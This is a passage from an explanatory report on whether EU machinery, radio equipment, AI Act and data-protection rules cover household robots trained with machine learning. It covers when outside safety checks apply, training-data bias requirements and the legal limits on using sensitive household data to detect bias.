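| Household appliance with a wireless connection | Probably not |
| Machinery that relies on machine learning for safety | Not directly; similar rules due by 2 August 2028 |
| Machinery that uses machine learning only to do chores | Unclear, but less likely |
| Medical device that needs an outside check, such as some care robots | Yes, from 2 August 2028 |

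The EU's Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027, excludes household appliances for domestic use, according to a summary by the standards distributor iTeh. A robot vacuum cleaner is an appliance, but a humanoid that cooks and folds clothes is harder to classify. If it counts as an appliance, EU radio equipment law would still cover its wireless connection. The European Commission notes that manufacturers can assess safety themselves under that law.

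If the robot counts as machinery, an outside check is compulsory only for six types listed in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. These include machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning for safety functions. A robot that relies on a learned model to notice people and stop might qualify, while one that learned its chores from demonstrations but has a simple mechanical limit on its force might not. It is also debatable whether a model that stops learning before it goes on sale is "self-evolving".

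The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) changed the rules for machinery in July 2026, after the Commission had published its draft guidelines. Article 10 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. For high-risk products that remain directly under the AI Act, Article 10 applies from the same date.

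Companies also lack detailed guidance on how much variety is enough. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the official standards for high-risk systems has come out, and it covers quality management. Legal research on bias in robots also offers little help with product law, since Londoño and colleagues excluded articles on product safety from their review.

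Even where Article 10(4) applies, it wouldn't require a company to cover all the world's homes, because regulators would judge skew against the homes of its intended customers. Under Article 42, they presume that a system complies if its training and test data reflect the setting where the company intends people to use it. A company that sells a robot for "modern fitted kitchens" could therefore comply with data from modern fitted kitchens.

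Most preference mismatches would fall outside these rules because they don't endanger anyone. Measuring some of them also raises a legal problem. A record that a family keeps separate sponges for meat and dairy can reveal its religion, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. Without the family's explicit consent, a company could use such a record to look for bias only under the strict conditions in the EU's new Article 4a. The possible bias must threaten health, safety or basic rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and other data must not be enough to detect it. The company must also delete the record once it has corrected the bias and can't share it with other parties, so outside auditors would never see it.
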